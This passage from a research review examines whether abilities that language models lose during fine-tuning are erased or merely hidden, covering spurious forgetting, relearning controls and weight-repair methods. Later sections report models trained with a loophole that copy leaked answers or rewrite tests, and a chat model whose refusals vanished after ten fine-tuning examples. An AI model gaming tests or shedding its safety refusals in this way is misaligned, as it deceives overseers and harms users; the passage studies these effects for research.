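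| Rounds | Narrowing allowed: average length | Narrowing allowed: true quality | Spread restored: average length | Spread restored: true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 15.8 | 200 | 15.8 |
| 3 | 278 | 20.1 | 320 | 21.5 |
| 8 | 299 | 20.9 | 519 | 24.7 |
| 15 | 300 | 21.0 | 798 | 15.8 |
| 20 | 300 | 21.0 | 998 | 0.0 |

If the generated data lose variety, the answers soon become too similar for selection to have much effect, and true quality levels off before it reaches its peak. If variety is restored, the average answer keeps getting longer, and quality rises, peaks and then falls. A developer who restores variety without correcting the proxy may therefore bring about a fall that the loss of variety had prevented.

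The score can also deteriorate if it depends on generated data. Zhang and Chen (2026) studied this in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, using a dataset of 71 samples and 4,088 measurements of gene activity. In each generation, a model produced the labels for the next. A screening rule then kept the genes most strongly related to the current labels. Over the generations, the rule kept fewer of the genes it would have chosen with real labels. Predictions got worse even when the final model was trained on real labels, because it could not use the discarded genes.

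This experiment selected variables rather than training examples, so it is only indirect evidence about filtering a model's answers. Zhang and Chen cite work by Qiao and colleagues showing that biased selection of training examples can speed up collapse. Zhang and Chen also find that accumulating data does not always protect the screening rule. More data make the ranking more precise, but they do not correct it if the generated labels have already put irrelevant genes above relevant ones.

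## Whether the lost ability is erased or hidden

When each model in a chain is trained on the previous model's output, an answer that drops out of the data is lost to every later model. When a single model's score falls during training, it is harder to tell whether the ability has been erased, because it may still be in the model's parameters.

A score can fall for three reasons. The ability is *erased* if the model can no longer do the task, and *hidden* if the model can still do it but usually does something else. Answers are *mis-scored* if they are right but in a form the test does not accept, as when Yuan's model wrote "1" instead of "Item 1". The table shows what we would see in each case.

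| Check | Erased | Hidden | Mis-scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the answers | Wrong | Wrong, sometimes answering a different task | Right, in the wrong form |
| Other prompts | No better than a model that never had the skill | Right with some prompts | Right once the prompt fixes the form |
| Many samples | Right only by luck | Right now and then | Right most of the time, once rescored |
| Brief retraining | As slow as learning from nothing | Faster than that | Very fast, since only the form must change |

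Real cases are often mixed. Reading the answers costs the least, and it should come first.

### Other prompts

In 2024, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed that fine-tuning biases a model toward its newest skills without removing the older ones, and reported that a different prompt could bring lost abilities back. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, thought the idea still lacked direct evidence from large models on natural text. They trained models on a series of tasks and then tested them again on the earlier ones. One model answered "Health and Wellness", a label from another task, when it should have labeled a pair of sentences "entailment", meaning that the second follows from the first. Adding a meaningless string to the prompt brought back the right answer.

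For each task, they took 100 questions that the model had answered correctly before the later training and now got wrong, and used a program to search for such a string. The strings restored more than 90% of the answers. But the program searched separately for each question, targeting the right answer or the opening of a right explanation, and a long enough search might make a model give any label. The natural control is to search for strings that produce a wrong label, or to run the search on a model that never learned the task.

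A single fixed prompt that restores performance on all the questions is better evidence that the ability was hidden than a different prompt for each question, because a fixed prompt cannot supply a separate answer to each. Worked examples in the prompt need a control, since a capable model can learn a new task from them. If every prompt tried fails, the ability may still be hidden, because an untried prompt might restore it.

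### Many samples

Pass@k can reveal an ability that a model now shows only rarely, but only if guessing is unlikely to succeed. On a question with four options, random guessing finds the right answer within 16 attempts 99% of the time.

Repeated failure doesn't prove that an ability has been erased, because a model that solves a problem on 1.2% of attempts still has about a 5% chance of failing 256 times in a row. When RLVR models stopped solving certain problems in 256 attempts, they lost the ability for most practical purposes, but they may still be able to solve some of those problems very rarely.

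### Brief retraining needs a control

A score can return after brief retraining because the ability was still there, or because the model learned it again. Telling these apart requires giving the same retraining to a control model that never had the skill. If 50 examples raise the first model's score from 10% to 80% and the control's from 10% to 75%, most of the first model's recovery came from learning the skill again.

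Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, avoided needing a second model by using arbitrary facts. They trained a model on the birthdays, employers and other details of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. At various points they retrained a copy of the model on half of the old questions, for one pass, and tested it on the other half. The copy taken after 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and the copy taken after all 62,500 steps still scored 96%. One person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. They use the term *spurious forgetting* for this kind of drop in accuracy, where the model still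 has the facts.

Their safety experiment is less conclusive. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every harmful request in a test until they trained it on ten examples that described it as an obedient agent, after which it refused none. Training it on ten refusals then brought its refusal rate back to about 99%. But refusing is a single habit, and ten examples might also teach it to a model that never had safety training.

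Having learned something before can give only a modest advantage in relearning it, when measured against a matched control. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in different ways on the same invented facts. One copy learned the right answer to a question, another saw the same names, answers and sentence forms but never the link between them, and a third learned a wrong answer. All three then trained on about 3,000 other facts before relearning the originals. The copy that had learned the right answer relearned it faster than the copy that had seen only its parts, and needed about 18% fewer updates than learning it from scratch.

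That figure is for partial forgetting. Before relearning began, the first copy still favored the right answer slightly more than the control did. Zhou tried to push the forgetting further, but the only method that nearly closed this gap also wrecked the model's ability to predict text. The first copy's advantage in relearning remained after a statistical adjustment for this head start.

The copy that had learned a wrong answer relearned no faster than the control, and slightly slower by some measures. Slow relearning can therefore come from interference by later learning, and does not prove that the old knowledge is gone.

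Other researchers have used relearning speed in the same way. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* reported in 2023 that small networks regained a suppressed skill within 100 to 1,000 steps, far fewer than a baseline network needed. *Lost but not erased* (2026) applies the test to speech models that have switched from one language to another and swaps layers between models to find which layers account for the faster relearning.

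### Hidden abilities can erode later

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found that an ability can be hidden first and erased much later in the same run. They trained a small language model on sequences from an artificial grammar, then continued on sequences that used only half of the grammar's rules. The deleted rules' share of the model's output soon fell from about half to almost nothing. But the model could still interpret those rules when they appeared in a sequence, predicting the continuation nearly as well as possible. It lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

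The two losses depended differently on the learning rate η, which sets the size of each step:

steps until the behaviour stops ∝ 1/η

steps until the internal representation is lost ∝ 1/η²

When the learning rate η is cut to a third, the behaviour takes three times as long to stop, but the representation takes nine times as long to erase. In t steps, a steady push moves the parameters a distance proportional to ηt, whereas random steps of the same size partly cancel and cover only about η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a fixed distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for a steady push and 1/η² for random steps. This suggests that training stops the behaviour by a steady push and erodes the representation through accumulated noise. When Luo and colleagues removed the steady push after the behaviour had stopped, the representation eroded at the same rate as before.

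A model trained on English and French and then on English alone followed the same order. Well before step 100, it stopped writing French, and its internal processing of French deteriorated only after that. The model recovered at once if French text returned to the training data before the deterioration, but it relearned French much less readily if the text returned later. The evidence from larger models is thinner, because the two losses separated only in some cases in code models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

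### How thousands of facts can disappear together

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how a model can lose many unrelated facts within a few steps and then regain them. Questions such as "The hometown of [name] is" resemble one another, so a training step on a new fact also moves the model's internal state for every old one. In their simplified model, the state h of an old fact changes at a rate of about

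dh/dt = −α · (average error gradient of the new facts)

where α measures how much the questions have in common. If the new answers all come from one group of cities, the errors agree, and every old fact shifts toward that group. This resembles the shared tendency that Ding blames for the collapse under majority voting.

Suppose the correct old answer is Boston, Denver is another of the old answers, and Lyon is one of the new answers. The model outputs the city with the highest logit.

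| State of the model | Boston | Denver | Lyon | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on new facts | 6 | 3 | 2 | Boston |
| After a shared shift of 5 toward new answers | 6 | 3 | 7 | Lyon |
| After further changes specific to this fact | 3 | 4 | 7 | Lyon |
| The same, with the shared shift removed | 3 | 4 | 2 | Denver |

The model's output is the same in the second and third rows. The fact is lost in the third row but only hidden in the second, because removing the shift there would restore Boston.

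Palit and colleagues trained a small transformer on facts about two sets of invented people, with a different group of answers for each set. They then trained it on new people whose answers all came from one of those groups. Recall of the set that used the other group collapsed, partly recovered without any further training on it, and then slowly declined. Subtracting the average change in the logits removed the collapse but not the slow decline. This is strong evidence that the facts had survived, because the correction was the same for every old fact about a given attribute and so could not have supplied any one person's hometown.

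The recovery happens because the network rescales its internal states to a fixed size, so a large shared shift leaves little room for the part that distinguishes one fact from another. Once the model starts to learn the new facts individually, training shrinks the shift to make room for that part.

*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) counts forgetting as true when internal representations have moved beyond a threshold. On this account, that definition can count a hidden ability as erased, because representations that shift together can move a long way and still be easy to move back.

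### Repairing the weights

Palit and colleagues then tracked facts that OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, knew before fine-tuning. When they trained it on invented people with random employers and hometowns, its recall of the old facts collapsed and later recovered. With real products and their manufacturers as the training data, recall kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact.

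Removing the single strongest component of the change in each weight matrix undid most of the loss in both cases, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. Further training had never brought back the facts lost in the product run, so a model's failure to recover a lost ability on its own is poor evidence that the ability was erased.

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, repaired a wider range of abilities without any retraining. Their method splits the change in each weight matrix into components of different strength, keeps the strong ones and discards the rest as noise:

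repaired weights = original weights + strong components of the change

For a square matrix, the cutoff is about 2.86 times the median strength. The procedure needs no training data and took at most three minutes on one graphics processor.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B separately on each of seven tasks, then gave each of the 14 resulting models nine other tests. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least 3 points and 55 rose by at least 3. The worst damage came from training Qwen on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The repair reversed 81% of the average loss and kept 97% of the accuracy on the trained task. The last column shows the results of averaging the original and fine-tuned weights.

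| Test | Original | Fine-tuned on MedQA | Repaired | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 63.1% | 75.3% | 75.5% | 75.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.0% | 1.1% | 81.6% | 85.9% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 53.2% | 26.4% | 60.0% | 59.2% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 47.7% | 36.7% | 50.3% | 49.7% |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 34.6% | 30.3% | 35.0% | 35.5% |

The model probably had not forgotten school mathematics when it scored 1.1% on GSM8K, since it still solved a quarter of the harder MATH-500 problems. The two tests use different prompts and scoring rules, and GSM8K requires an exact number, so the model may have answered in a form that didn't count as correct. Reading a few dozen of its answers would show whether this happened.

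The repair uses the original weights, so it does not prove that the fine-tuned model had kept the abilities. Discarding the entire change would restore every old ability, including any that fine-tuning had erased. However, the abilities came back while the medical gains stayed, so learning the medical questions did not require losing the mathematics.

Noise is a plausible cause of the damage and fits the slow erosion that Luo and colleagues measured. But plain averaging, which weakens strong and weak components alike, reversed 76% of the average loss, so the results do not show that noise is the cause. Palit and colleagues restored facts by removing the strongest component, which Abro and Tahir would keep. Both edits could work if the early collapse comes from a shared shift and later damage from accumulated noise, but nobody has compared them on the same model.

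A repair can also cause damage. Training Qwen on logic questions from ReClor left its TriviaQA score within 3 points of the original 47.7%, but the repair then lowered it to 28.9%. A failed repair therefore shows only that this particular edit did not work.

### After the exploit is removed

A model that has learned to cheat may still be able to do the task honestly. Removing the exploit tests this if the results include the right comparisons.

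*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained some models on mathematics and code in clean environments, and trained others with a loophole until they earned more reward than the honestly trained ones. In one pair of 3-billion-parameter Qwen models, the cheating model had learned to copy an answer leaked in the prompt. It failed when the researchers removed the leaked answer or replaced it with a wrong one. The wrong-answer test shows only that the model copies. Removing the answer is a more informative test, but the model could fail it either because it lost an ability or because it never learned what the honest model learned.

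The starting model's score without the hint would show whether the cheating model lost ability or only failed to gain it. If the two models score the same, training on the loophole neither taught nor erased any mathematics. In the two reasoning tasks plotted in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026), accuracy on the exploitable training problems climbed steeply while test accuracy stagnated or fluctuated, which looks more like a plateau than a loss. If the cheating model scores below the starting model, brief retraining without the loophole could show whether the ability is hidden or erased, using a model that never had the ability as the control.

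Cheating can depend on the prompt. In one experiment with their number puzzle, Khalifa and colleagues told two models during training that they could rewrite the test, and both did so almost every time. When they left this notice out of the prompt after training, the cheating nearly disappeared. The drop in cheating alone does not show that the models solved the puzzles, because the strict warning also made cheating rare but left the puzzles unsolved.

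### What it costs to restore an ability

For a user who asks once, in the ordinary way, a hidden ability is no more useful than an erased one. A model that scores 1.1% on school mathematics gives that user a wrong or unusable answer about 99 times in 100, so its true performance has fallen even if a test can recover the ability.

The distinction matters more to the developer, who may be able to restore a hidden ability with a better prompt, a few examples or an edit to the weights. Restoring an erased one requires the original training data or an earlier copy of the model. The developer can also prevent some hiding. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, keeping the lowest layers fixed during later training raised accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while the other methods they tried reached at most 22%.

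Easy recovery is a drawback when the hidden ability is dangerous. Safety training that only stops a model from giving harmful answers may leave the underlying knowledge in place, and a small amount of further training can then bring the answers back.
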